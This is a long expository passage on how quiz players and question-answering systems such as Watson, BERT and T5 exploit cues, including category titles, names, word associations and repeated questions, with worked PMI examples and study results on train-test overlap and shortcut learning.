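On *Jeopardy!* the first cue is the category title, which contestants see before any clues. Some titles are puns, such as "tutu much" for clues about ballet. Others contain part of the question. Ferrucci and colleagues mention "Who appointed me to the Supreme Court?", where each clue is the name of a judge. The title shows that every answer is a US president, so there are fewer than 50 possible answers. A title like "Potpourri" doesn't narrow the answer at all.

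A category title may also restrict the spelling of the answer. In a category called "Starts & Ends with 'A'", one clue asked which country acted as go-between in 1981 to secure the release of 52 Americans held by Iran. Only nine of the 193 members of the United Nations have English names that start and end with A, so the title adds 4.4 bits of information to the word "country". Two of the nine, Armenia and Antigua and Barbuda, were not yet independent when Iran freed the hostages that January. That leaves Albania, Algeria, Andorra, Angola, Argentina, Australia and Austria. Someone who knows a little about diplomacy would favour Algeria, which is the right answer.

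Prager, Brown and Chu-Carroll (2012), in *Special Questions and techniques*, estimate that 13 per cent of *Jeopardy!* clues restrict the answer's letters, length, rhyme or the like. They gave Watson a component that checked candidate answers against these restrictions. On 561 clues where the component detected a restriction, accuracy rose from 63.6 to 75.0 per cent, a larger gain than type scoring had brought across all clues. The restrictions helped only in choosing among candidates Watson had already found, not in finding them, because an encyclopedia article about Algeria doesn't mention that the country's name starts and ends with A.

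Contestants can work out a category's unstated rule from the answers to earlier clues, and so could Watson. It used about 75,000 past answers to estimate how often an answer would obey a given rule by accident. Very few answers contain the letter I four times, for example, so three such answers in a row are unlikely to be a coincidence. When Watson calculated that a rule was more than 96 per cent likely, it applied the rule to the rest of the category. Prager and colleagues tested this on 122 categories by giving Watson one right answer and one rule-breaking wrong answer for each. Learning from earlier answers led Watson to reject 16 more of the wrong answers, but also one right answer.

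Two recurring categories have rules that regular viewers know. In "Before and After", the clue describes two things whose names overlap. One clue combines a film about a typical day in the life of the Beatles with a zombie classic by George Romero, and the answer is "A Hard Day's Night of the Living Dead". In "Rhyme Time", the two halves of the answer rhyme. "It's where Pele stores his ball" could describe a cabinet, a drawer or a locker, but only "locker" rhymes with "soccer".

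The overlap or rhyme lets a contestant check a guess, and someone who knows one half can use it to search for the other. These rules helped Watson less. It got 29 of 75 "Before and After" clues right (39 per cent) and 15 of 49 "Rhyme Time" clues (about 30 per cent), compared with about 70 per cent of a general set of clues. Prager and colleagues examined 184 "Before and After" clues and found that the most common cause of failure was a failed search, mostly because half a clue often didn't contain enough information to identify anything.

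Wordplay in a question can also hint at the answer. A quiz league asked Izzo which breed of dog features in the photographer William Wegman's "warmly whimsical and witty works". Izzo had never heard of Wegman, but he noticed all the Ws and correctly guessed Weimaraner, though he admits whippet would have fitted too.

### Names as cues

Setters include type words and category titles deliberately, but the name of the person a question is about also carries information, whether or not the setter meant it to. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, imagine a quiz in which someone correctly says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French. The questioner then remembers that Jean is a typical French name and asks about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname, and the person wrongly answers "Italian".

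BERT gave these two answers. It also gave Annick Alane's native language as English and Orane Demazis's as Albanian, though both were French-speaking. Poerner and colleagues removed questions from LAMA, the collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, in two steps to find out how much such guesses contributed to BERT's score.

First they deleted every question whose answer was part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This removed 12 per cent of the questions. Next they checked personal names in questions about languages, nationalities and places of birth or death. For Jean Marais, they gave BERT the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then the same sentence with "Marais". If French was among BERT's top three answers for either name, they deleted the question about Marais's native language. The remaining questions make up LAMA-UHN, short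 for "unhelpful names".

| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-large | Model that cannot see the spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2% | 30.6% | 29.1% |
| Without answers contained in the name | 22.3% | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Also without revealing personal names (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 28.2% |

BERT-base lost 9 points in all, nearly 7 of them in the first step, so most of the loss came from questions like the one about the Fiat rather than from Italian-sounding surnames. But the second step affected only a few relations, and the score is an average over all of them, so the drop on questions about people must have been larger than the roughly two points lost overall in that step.

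The last column makes it less likely that the deleted questions were simply easier, for instance because Marais is a famous actor whose language BERT really knew. In that version of BERT-base, Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with numbers that represented the person or thing and came from Wikipedia's text and links, so the model could not use the spelling. Its score hardly changed when the questions were deleted.

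A correct answer based on a name may come from a different part of the model than a recalled fact. For example, a model may answer that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because it has stored that fact or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built test sets that separate exact recall from such rules of thumb and from guesswork. Recall depended mainly on processing in the models' middle layers, while rules of thumb and guesswork depended on late layers, close to the output.

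Recent work uses names as clues to nationality. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) has a language model recall well-known people who share a person's name, then uses their nationalities to predict that person's. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) points out that any such method is limited because a name like "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries. Neither paper measures how much names contribute to a current model's quiz score.

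### Questions with most of their words missing

Another way to see which words a model relies on is to remove words until its answer changes. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) did this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a paragraph given to the model. They repeatedly deleted a word that seemed to matter little to the model's prediction, and stopped when any further deletion would have changed the answer.

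One experiment tested a model on questions about paragraphs, after cutting the questions to just over two words on average. One paragraph described how Nikola Tesla took money that John Jacob Astor had given him for a lighting system and spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on, the model answered correctly, and it gave the same answer with more confidence when the question was cut to the single word "did". On 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, human readers who saw the complete questions scored 80.6 on the F1 measure, while another group who saw the shortened ones scored 31.7.

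In another example, the paragraph mentioned two football teams that practised at different universities, and the question was where the Broncos had practised. The word "Broncos" was removed first because the model treated it as the least important. Without it, no reader could tell which team the question was about, but the model still answered with the Broncos' university.

These models were given the paragraph, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can answer a question from memory after seeing only two of its words. It also doesn't show that the model ignored the other words when they were present. Nobody had trained it to be unsure about fragments. When Feng and colleagues did, it needed about five words to keep its answer, and its accuracy on complete questions stayed at about 78 per cent.

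Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran a similar experiment on eight current language models. In their main task, which tests inference rather than trivia, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They removed all the nouns and calculated how much of each model's lead over random guessing remained. OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 89.3 per cent with complete sentences, 56 points above chance, and kept 70 per cent of that lead without nouns.

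The seven models that answered directly kept between 36 and 70 per cent of their lead on MNLI, an older collection, but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, which was written to fool strong models. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers and kept about as much on ANLI (38 per cent) as on MNLI (43 per cent), though this was on a smaller sample.

The models could have seen MNLI during training, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had new sentence pairs written, some in MNLI's style and some without its known cues, such as "not" in contradictions. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their lead on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without cues. When they left only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", the seven models they tested this way did better on the pairs without cues. The models had evidently used the small words that MNLI's writers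 tended to put in.

Another of their tests is closer to a quiz, with yes-or-no questions about biomedicine and passages of evidence for each. When given the full questions without the evidence, six models kept 64 to 89 per cent of their lead over chance. The researchers found no useful cues in the wording of these questions, and think the models most likely knew the answers already. A model can therefore do well on incomplete input either by finding a shortcut or by already knowing the answer.

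### When using a cue is part of understanding

A setter who writes "this planet" wants the reader to think of planets, so using the type word is part of understanding the clue. "She", "Russian", "1972" and the rules of "Rhyme Time" are also conditions that the answer has to meet. A contestant who uses them to reach Algeria or Merle Haggard has read the clue properly, even if the last step is a guess.

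This defence does not apply to guessing from an Italian-sounding surname. Ceccaldi's name is real evidence about his native language, and it is sensible to use it when there is nothing else to go on. But the question does not require the answer to match the name, so someone who relies on the match has shown knowledge of surnames, not of Ceccaldi. The defence applies even less to guessing from test writers' habits, such as putting "not" in contradictions, because those habits do not affect whether one sentence follows from another.

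A model that uses a cue of this second kind may still understand the question. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that every model scored between 93 and 98 per cent on the new pairs without the known cues when given complete sentences, so the models could answer without those cues. Changing one detail of a question is a more direct check. If the question about the Broncos named the other team, the right answer would change, and so should the model's. If Daniel Ceccaldi had used a French-sounding stage name, his native language would have been the same, so the model's answer should not change.

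## Answering by association between clue words and names

Some combinations of words in a clue suggest a single person. *Jeopardy!* players call these Pavlov clues, or Pavlovs, after the physiologist whose dogs learned to salivate at a signal that came before food. Gozlan gives "Iowa painter" for Grant Wood and "Norwegian playwright" for Henrik Ibsen as famous examples. Someone who has memorised the Ibsen pair can answer many questions about him without having seen or read any of his plays.

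Pavlovs work because a quiz for a general audience hardly ever asks about more than one painter from Iowa or playwright from Norway, though both places have had many. A Pavlov becomes unreliable when a small category has two famous members. In *Week 207*, the quizbowl writer dekidder says this happens often and takes extra work. Even when there is only one likely answer, dekidder advises learning several common clues to it and roughly where and when it belongs. That gives a player something to guess and a reason to hold back when a clue doesn't fit.

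Players find Pavlovs, clue words associated with particular answers, by counting how often expressions recur. Thomas (2019), in *Quizzing for Dollars*, built a study list from expressions that recur in 356,607 *Jeopardy!* clues and their answers. One of his examples is "this Carthaginian", from a clue about Hannibal working out how to get elephants over the Alps. Setters still use such phrases. The Jeopardy! Fan's *J!6 Clue Archive* (2025) includes a clue about "this Carthaginian general" and another, in a category on architects, about the "Finnish-American" behind Dulles International Airport and the Gateway Arch. The nationality and the category suggest the surname Saarinen, but two well-known architects had that name, Eliel and his son Eero, so players need the buildings to choose Eero.

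Gozlan borrowed his method from another contestant, Colin Davy. His program gathered all the clues with the same answer, removed obvious words such as "book" and "author", and put the remaining common words on a flashcard. Nationalities worked well but years didn't work at all, probably because a person's nationality is the same in every clue, while the years vary with the event.

The cards also let Gozlan scan a clue for keywords and have an answer ready before the host finished reading. He thinks this worked more often than not, but in his own game he saw the word "valley" and answered "Indus", which was far from correct.

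Quizbowl players call some of this "fraud", which PACE's *Quizbowl Lexicon* defines as answering correctly without knowing any of the clues read so far, usually by working from the period or from the language of the names. According to QBWiki, one player may call an answer fraud while another calls it lateral thinking. In a message kept on the site, a player recommends treating the game as "glorified word-association", because it is hard to recall a large amount of organised knowledge quickly enough. But QBWiki's advice to writers criticises setters who see sentences as an inconvenience on the way to the next word-association clue.

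Setters sometimes block a misleading association by ruling out the wrong answer it suggests. Quizbowl Stats' *Jean Sibelius* reproduces a question that describes the composer as "not Tchaikovsky" before mentioning a symphony that opens with a long clarinet solo in E minor. Tchaikovsky's Fifth Symphony also opens with clarinets in E minor, so a player who knew only that would otherwise have given the wrong name.

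Associations can be looser than a Pavlov. One *Jeopardy!* tiebreaker began "Drink up!" and asked for the dynasty that ruled France for most of the 17th and 18th centuries and gave its name to a famous street in New Orleans. A contestant who knows no French history can still get to Bourbon from the drink or the street. J! Archive's *Help* uses the term "Tease-Out Metric" for how easily a contestant can reach an answer through such side information, but notes that it has no scale and so isn't really a metric.

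### Putting a number on an association

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) does have a scale. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here x is a cue, y is an answer, p(x) and p(y) are the shares of questions that have each one, and p(x, y) is the share that have both. A PMI of zero means that the cue and the answer occur together as often as expected by chance, and each additional bit doubles that frequency. A negative PMI means that they occur together less often than expected by chance.

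Suppose an archive holds 100,000 questions, of which 200 contain "Norwegian" and 1,000 contain "playwright". The candidate answers are the Swedish playwright August Strindberg, the living Norwegian playwright Jon Fosse, and Ibsen. All the counts are invented.

| Answer | Questions | With "Norwegian" | With "playwright" | PMI with "Norwegian" | PMI with "playwright" | Probability after both cues |
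|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibsen | 60 | 30 | 36 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 86% |
| Fosse | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 11% |
| Strindberg | 20 | 1 | 12 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 3% |

By chance, we would expect 200 × 60 ÷ 100,000 = 0.12 questions with both Ibsen and "Norwegian". The archive has 30, which is 250 times as many, so their PMI is log₂ 250, or about 8.0. "Playwright" has the same PMI with all three men, so it helps rule out everyone else but doesn't help choose among the three.

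Fosse has the highest PMI with "Norwegian" because four of his five questions contain the word, compared with half of Ibsen's. A contestant who went by PMI alone would therefore say Fosse, although Ibsen is the answer far more often. PMI measures how much a cue raises an answer's probability, not how high the probability ends up. To get that, one adds the PMI to the logarithm of the answer prior:

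log₂ P(y | x) = log₂ P(y) + PMI(x, y)

Adding up the PMIs of several cues gives the formula for combining a prior with cues, written in logarithms, and makes the same assumption that the cues are independent. The last column of the table gives the results, scaled so that the three probabilities add up to 100 per cent, and Ibsen's is well above the other two.

The same calculation goes wrong on this clue: "A Norwegian playwright hung this rival's portrait in his study." The playwright is Ibsen, and the answer is Strindberg. The clue contains the same two cues, so Ibsen still gets 86 per cent and Strindberg 3. More counting would help if earlier questions about Strindberg had mentioned the portrait. But counting "Norwegian" and "playwright" cannot show that the clue describes Ibsen while the answer is his rival. A word-matcher makes the same mistake with Ford and Nixon, and a contestant in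 a hurry can make it too.

### Strong associations and contestants' accuracy

Bhatia and Walasek (2018), in *Association and response accuracy in the wild*, tested whether *Jeopardy!* contestants do better when a clue and its answer are closely associated. They measured association with word vectors, lists of 300 numbers that the program GloVe had computed from word counts in six billion words of Wikipedia and news text. Words that tend to appear near the same words get similar vectors. Bhatia and Walasek averaged the vectors of the words in each clue, did the same for the answer, and took the cosine of the angle between the two averages. The cosine runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean a closer association.

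The researchers divided 272,412 ordinary clues into ten equal groups by strength of association. At least one of the three contestants gave the right answer to about 82 per cent of the clues in the weakest group and about 87 per cent in the second strongest. Easy clues also tend to have stronger associations, but the relationship between association and right answers remained when the researchers accounted for a clue's dollar value, round and year. It was weaker for clues with higher dollar values.

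The five-point difference is modest and doesn't show that contestants were guessing. People are likely to know facts that are often written about, and those facts also produce strong associations in text. Accuracy fell slightly for the clues with the strongest associations. Bhatia and Walasek suggest that some of those clues have several tempting answers, as may be true of a clue with the words "Norwegian playwright".

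The effect was smaller on Daily Doubles, where one contestant bets on a clue and answers without competing for the buzzer. An increase in association from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.18 on ordinary clues and by 1.35 on Daily Doubles. In Final Jeopardy there was no significant relationship. The researchers think that people rely more on association when they are in a hurry. But according to J! Archive, contestants mostly tease out answers on Daily Doubles and in Final Jeopardy, because ordinary clues leave too little time. Both could be right, because a memorised pair like "Welsh" and Dylan Thomas comes to mind at once, whereas getting from "Drink up!" to a French dynasty may take a while. An average of word vectors is more likely to pick up the memorised pair.

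### Machines that counted names

Early web-based question-answering programs used repetition. The program in Clarke, Cormack and Lynam's *Exploiting Redundancy in Question Answering* (2001) retrieved passages that matched the words of a question, then favoured candidate answers that appeared in many of them. It gave less weight to words that are common everywhere, much as PMI does. It didn't have to understand the passages, because if enough people have written about a fact, the right name will usually appear near the question's words more often than any wrong one.

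*Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* suits this method because it gives four possible answers, so a program only has to compare them. In *1 Billion Pages = 1 Million Dollars?*, Lam, Pennock and colleagues (2003) built a program that sent the questions and options to search engines and combined several ways of scoring the results. It correctly answered about 75 per cent of the questions from a CD-ROM version of the game, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

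Watson began with a similar step. The document search that Chu-Carroll and Fan describe turned a clue's main words and phrases into a query and retrieved the 50 Wikipedia articles that matched it best. Each article's title was a possible answer. This works when a clue lists well-known facts about its answer. Merle Haggard's article mentions the robbery and the pardon in the clue about him, so it matches even if the program cannot work out who pardoned whom. The right title was among the 50 for 66.5 per cent of 2,000 *Jeopardy!* clues.

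The method works less well when the answer's own article leaves out the fact in the clue. The answer to one clue was the country that Aleksander Kwasniewski became president of in 1995. An article about a country rarely lists all its past presidents, but the first sentence of Kwasniewski's article mentions Poland. Watson therefore ran another search, restricted to articles whose titles appeared in the clue. In a third search, it looked for short passages anywhere in Wikipedia. It needed this search for a clue about something with the motto "Non Sanz Droict" that Shakespeare helped his father obtain. The answer, a coat of arms, turned up in articles on other subjects, such as a play by Ben Jonson.

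| Search | Clues for which it found the answer |
|---|---|
| Articles that match the clue | 66.5% |
| Passages from articles named in the clue | 49.8% |
| Passages from all articles | 64.4% |
| All three together | 81.4% |

For about one clue in ten, only the search for matching articles succeeded. These figures overstate how well the search worked, because a passage counted as a success if it contained the answer, even in a sentence unrelated to the question. They also include clues for which Watson found the right answer but didn't choose it. Watson kept the right answer in its list of candidates for 75.3 per cent of the clues and gave it as its final answer for 59.3 per cent. Matching words worked well for finding candidate answers, but Watson needed other evidence, including its scores for answer type, to choose between them.

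Quizbowl programs took word matching further by ignoring word order. *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification* (Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2015) describes a deep averaging network, which averages the vectors of all the words in a question and passes the result through a small neural network that picks an answer. "Ford pardoned Nixon" and "Nixon pardoned Ford" have the same average, so the program can't tell them apart.

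On history questions, the network got about 46 per cent right after the first sentence and 72 per cent after the whole question. An earlier program that used the grammar of each sentence scored about 47 and 74 per cent, so grammar added very little. Like other early quizbowl programs, both programs chose only among common answers, which makes association more effective.

The rise from the first sentence to the last reflects how setters order the clues. Rodriguez and colleagues note that the final clues are often easy for computers because they feature prominently in Wikipedia and in many earlier questions. In the *Magic Flute* question, the last sentence names Mozart, but the first mentions only "the librettist". A program has to work out that this is Emanuel Schikaneder, whose name never appears in the question, before it can use its information about him.

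### Co-occurrence in language models

Language models learn from the same kind of text that these programs searched, so they might also answer with the name that appears most often with the subject. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Barack Obama was born in ___". A model might ignore the word "born" and answer "Chicago" because the city often appears in the same sentence as Obama.

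A correlation between such counts and a model's answers would not show that the counts influence the answers, because true facts also tend to produce high counts. The direct test would be to change how often Obama and Chicago appear together and retrain the model, but that was too expensive. Elazar and colleagues instead estimated the effect by making comparisons within the existing text.

They took facts from LAMA and counted how often each subject shared a sentence with each possible answer in the models' training text, English Wikipedia and a collection of books. For each subject they then compared the most frequent partner with the runner-up. The browser Safari, for example, shared 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. The two candidates had the same subject and the same sentence to complete, and the researchers also took account of how large the counts were. The estimated effect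 is

effect = Σ [P(Y | top partner, z) − P(Y | runner-up, z)] P(z), over every z

where Y means that the model gives that candidate as its answer and z is one of five bands of counts, from at most one shared sentence to more than 1,000.

Besides ordinary sentences, Elazar and colleagues used 194 wordings that called for the same type of answer but changed the relation, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___". The model still answered "France" in that example, although a model that attended to the wording should not.

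They also tested whether a model repeats an answer because the exact sentence was in its training text, and whether it gives the answer that most often appeared with the wording, whatever the subject. The second habit resembles the answer prior that Cao and colleagues measured by hiding the subject. All the effects are in percentage points.

| Model | Exact sentence | Answer that goes with the wording | Answer that goes with the subject |
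|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| Average of 25 other BERT models | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

Being the subject's most frequent partner thus made BERT-base 18.5 points more likely to give a candidate as its answer. A program that always chose that partner would score 100 on this measure, one that always gave the correct answer would score 0.23, and untrained models with random settings scored close to zero. The 25 other BERT models differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training text, so the effect was not a fluke of one training run. RoBERTa relied more on the wording. Elazar and colleagues suspect that this is because, unlike the other models, it was not trained to compare sentences.

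The effect of the subject's partner varied widely between relations, which the averages don't show. For the 25 BERT models, it was 57.7 points for manufacturers, 57.6 for capitals and 50.8 for continents, but only 1.9 for places of birth and almost zero for occupations. Much of BERT's success on capitals may therefore come from how often a capital and its country appear together. A small effect doesn't prove knowledge either, since the model may not have retained the fact or may have guessed in some other way.

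The estimates depend on the researchers having accounted for everything that affects both the counts and the answers, which nobody can check. The sentences with "not" are also stranger than most quiz questions, and all 32 models were small by today's standards. The study is good evidence that BERT-type models used association, but its percentages don't apply to current models.

### When extra clues make a question easier

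Trivia writers often attach a second description to an answer. Trivia Hall of Fame calls this "doubling up" and gives the example of Atlas, the mythological figure who held up the earth, whose name also belongs to the vertebra that holds up the head. A player who recognises either description can answer the question. If 60 per cent of players know the myth, 30 per cent know the vertebra and the two are independent, then 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72 per cent know at least one.

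A "double-decker" is supposed to make the player answer one question to get to the next. The glossary's example asks which classic television series starred a man who was also in *Incubus*, a film entirely in Esperanto. The man is William Shatner, so the series is *Star Trek*. But someone who has never heard of *Incubus* may connect an invented language with science fiction and say *Star Trek* without thinking of Shatner.

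A shortcut of this kind can account for most of the right answers. Suppose that 20 per cent of players know who starred in *Incubus* and 95 per cent of those can name his series. That means 19 per cent answer in the intended way. If 30 per cent of the others guess *Star Trek*, they add another 24 per cent, which brings the total to 43 per cent. More than half of the players who are right would then have guessed the series without identifying the actor.

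Researchers have run into the same difficulty with HotpotQA, a collection of questions written to make readers combine facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, usually mixed with eight irrelevant ones. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a program that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine them. It scored 67 on the F1 measure, about as well as programs designed to connect paragraphs. People still answered over 80 per cent of the questions without seeing all the paragraphs they were supposed to need.

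One question asked for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to find that the reserve protects bonobos, then look up their former name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question was about an animal, so the reader could ignore the reserve. This shortcut relies on the type of answer rather than an association between the reserve and the name. A model answering from memory has no paragraphs to search, but its training text may have mentioned the first thing named in a question together with the final answer.

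In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out answering by association. They studied questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model is meant to use two facts, that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it could also answer "United States" because Johansson is American, or because the country is a common answer. The researchers removed questions whose starting name (here, Johansson) and answer might have appeared together in the training data, along with questions that models could guess in other ways. They then tested each model on questions for which it knew both facts separately, and asked it to answer without writing down the intermediate step.

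The best models combined the facts about 80 per cent of the time when the hidden step was a country, but only about 5 per cent of the time when it was a year, as in the Johansson question. So models can sometimes connect two facts without a shortcut, but a right answer about Johansson and the Olympics would be weak evidence that a model had done this. Models did much better when they could write out the intermediate step.

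## Repeated questions and reused clues

A player who has heard a question before can answer it from memory instead of working it out. TriviaQA's test questions include "What is measured by a Hygrometer?", and its questions for training programs include "what does a hygrometer measure?" A program that has stored the answer to the training question (humidity) can answer the test question just by matching it to the training question with the same meaning.

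A new question may also have the same answer as an earlier one. A program that has been given a hundred questions with the answer Japan still needs a clue to choose Japan this time, but it can choose from the answers to earlier questions, and question writers use only a few names often. A writer may also reuse a clue. Someone who has memorised that Michael Faraday began as a bookbinder's apprentice can identify him in any question that mentions the apprenticeship, without knowing any physics.

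### Overlap in three collections

In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) counted repeated questions and answers in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, a smaller set of search-engine questions. Researchers train programs on one part of each collection and test them on another. Repetition between the two parts is called train–test overlap.

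No question appears word for word in both the training and test parts of TriviaQA. But the split was random, so two wordings of the same question often end up in different parts. Nearly 80 per cent of the questions are for training, so if a test question has one rewording elsewhere in the collection, the chance that programs train on that rewording is also nearly 80 per cent.

| Collection | Training questions | Test questions | Test questions with an old answer | Test questions that are repeats |
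|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79,168 | 3,610 | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 78,785 | 11,313 | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 3,778 | 2,032 | 57.9% | 27.5% |

A program counted a test question's answer as repeated if any accepted form of it was also accepted for a training question. TriviaQA's figure is higher partly because it accepts an average of 13.7 forms of each answer, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions, which gives more chances of a match.

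Repeated questions are harder for a program to recognise, so three people looked for them by hand in a sample of 1,000 test questions from each collection. For each test question, they read up to 50 training questions with the same or a similar answer and decided whether any was a paraphrase. Two of them judged the same 100 examples and agreed on 93 per cent.

Lewis and colleagues examined 100 of the repeats and found that 81 differed from the training question by only one or two words. Matching five of them to the training question required real understanding. For example, one test question asks on which North Sea island both St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived. The training question asks on which English island Aidan founded a monastery, and adds that a 1970s folk-rock band has the same name. The answer to both is Lindisfarne, but the questions share little except the clue about Aidan, so the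 test question is almost a new question with a reused clue.

Some of the matches are too loose. One pairs a question about when the Mets last won the World Series with one about when they won the pennant, which is a different title. Such pairs still help a program that copies answers, because both questions have the same accepted answer in the collection.

### Scores on repeated and new questions

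Lewis and colleagues then scored seven programs separately on repeated questions, new questions with old answers, and new questions with new answers. Three of the programs were open-book, meaning that they searched Wikipedia before answering. Two were closed-book: BART, and a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters. The other two could only copy answers from the training questions. These are the exact-match scores on Natural Questions:

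| Program | All questions | Repeated question | New question, old answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (open-book) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG (open-book) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR (open-book) | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5 (closed-book) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying, by meaning | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
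| Copying, by shared words | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

T5 did better than any other program on repeated questions, even though it couldn't look anything up. When both the question and the answer were new, it got fewer than one in ten right. BART almost never gave a correct answer that hadn't appeared in its training. On TriviaQA, BART scored 67.3, 16.3 and 0.8 on the same three groups, and Fusion-in-Decoder scored 87.5, 66.9 and 42.8.

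Multiplying each group's score by its share of the questions shows how much it contributed to the total. About 32.5 per cent of the Natural Questions test set are repeats, 31.1 per cent are new questions with old answers, and 36.4 per cent have new answers. For T5, this gives

0.325 × 77.2 + 0.311 × 22.2 + 0.364 × 9.4 = 25.1 + 6.9 + 3.4 = 35.4

The result is slightly below T5's actual score of 36.6 because the share of repeated questions is an estimate from a sample. About 70 per cent of T5's points came from repeated questions. The same calculation gives 46 per cent for Fusion-in-Decoder and 86 per cent for BART.

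### Copying the nearest question

The copying programs are nearest-neighbour systems. For each test question, they find the most similar training question and repeat its answer. One measures similarity by the words the questions share, giving more weight to rare words. The other compares vectors that represent the questions' meanings. Neither can give an answer that isn't in the training set.

The program that compared meanings still beat BART on two of the three collections. It led by only 0.2 points on Natural Questions, or about seven questions, and by 28.9 to 26.7 on TriviaQA. On WebQuestions it lost, 26.4 to 27.4. On the repeated questions in TriviaQA and WebQuestions, it also beat DPR, which could search all of Wikipedia. A score in the high twenties on these collections therefore doesn't show that a program can answer new questions.

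Copying occasionally worked on new questions too, when the most similar training question happened to have the same answer. It gave the right answer to 7 per cent of new questions in Natural Questions and 17.1 per cent in WebQuestions.

### Stock clues in quizbowl

Quizbowl writers noticed the same problem in their own questions and call an overused clue a stock clue. In the older sense, a stock clue comes up far more often than its academic importance justifies. PACE gives Faraday's apprenticeship as an example. Many players now use the term for any common clue, and according to QBWiki's *A thing*, some apply it to a clue that has come up only once.

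In *Jerry Vinokurov's Guide to Writing Questions*, Vinokurov objects that lazy writers recycle stock clues and players memorise them. His worst example is questions about the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, which repeatedly opened with his writing on Indo-European languages because writers had only one other published work of his to mention. He advises writers to search an archive of old questions for their topic and drop any opening clue that has appeared many times.

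Stock clues do less harm at the end of a question, where Rodriguez and colleagues say they belong. At the start, they let someone who has memorised a title beat someone who has read the book. *Subash Maddipoti's Tips on Question Writing* gives the example of a question that begins "His first novel *Cup of Gold*", which players can answer with "John Steinbeck" without having read any of his work. The guide's editors add that old questions often mention authors' first works, and recommend describing a thing before naming it. A question on *The Return of the Native* should describe Clym Yeobright as a former diamond merchant who is losing his eyesight before it names him.

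Maddipoti tells writers to choose answers that have already come up at least twice at a similar level, since new writers tend to pick ones that are too hard. Reusing answers favours players who study old questions, but Vinokurov accepts this because he thinks they would have an advantage whatever the writers did.

Clues recur often enough for a simple program to use them. Rodriguez and colleagues joined all the training questions with the same answer into one document. Their program searched these documents for the best match to each new question and gave that document's answer. It could combine clues from several old questions, whereas a nearest-neighbour system copies the answer from one. The program did well on complete questions but often failed when given only the first sentence.

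Rodriguez and colleagues also split their questions by date, testing only on championship questions from 2015 onwards. Like a player, the program could then study only past questions, though the split doesn't remove old clues from the test.

*Jeopardy!* normally uses new clues, but when a writers' strike left it short of them in 2023, its producers planned to reuse some from earlier seasons. According to Scripps News' *Jeopardy to use repeat questions and contestants amid WGA strike*, the executive producer thought it would be unfair to give new contestants reused material, so the show planned to bring back former contestants.

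### What Watson learned from past clues

Watson trained on about 25,000 past *Jeopardy!* clues, but not in order to store their answers. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, explain that it produced candidate answers for each clue, 5.7 million in all, or about 230 per clue. Each candidate had 550 evidence scores and a label for right or wrong. From these examples, Watson learned a weight for each score:

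confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ))

The x's are a candidate's scores and the β's are the weights. A large positive weight means a high score usually went with a right answer. The weights apply to kinds of evidence, not particular people or places, so repeating an old clue would not by itself lead Watson to the old answer.

IBM's researchers also took care not to tailor Watson to its test clues. Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013) report in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* that the developers studied one set of clues for ideas and never looked at the sets used for training and testing. Watson correctly answered 71.1 per cent of 3,508 unseen clues.

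Noever and McKee write that, because of how it was built, Watson would score zero on clues broadcast afterward. This is hard to reconcile with IBM's result. Watson could not have known about later events, but many new clues are about earlier events.

### When the training set is the web

Lewis and colleagues could compare test questions with a known list of training questions. A current language model's training data also includes a large part of the web, which may contain the test itself, a problem researchers call contamination.

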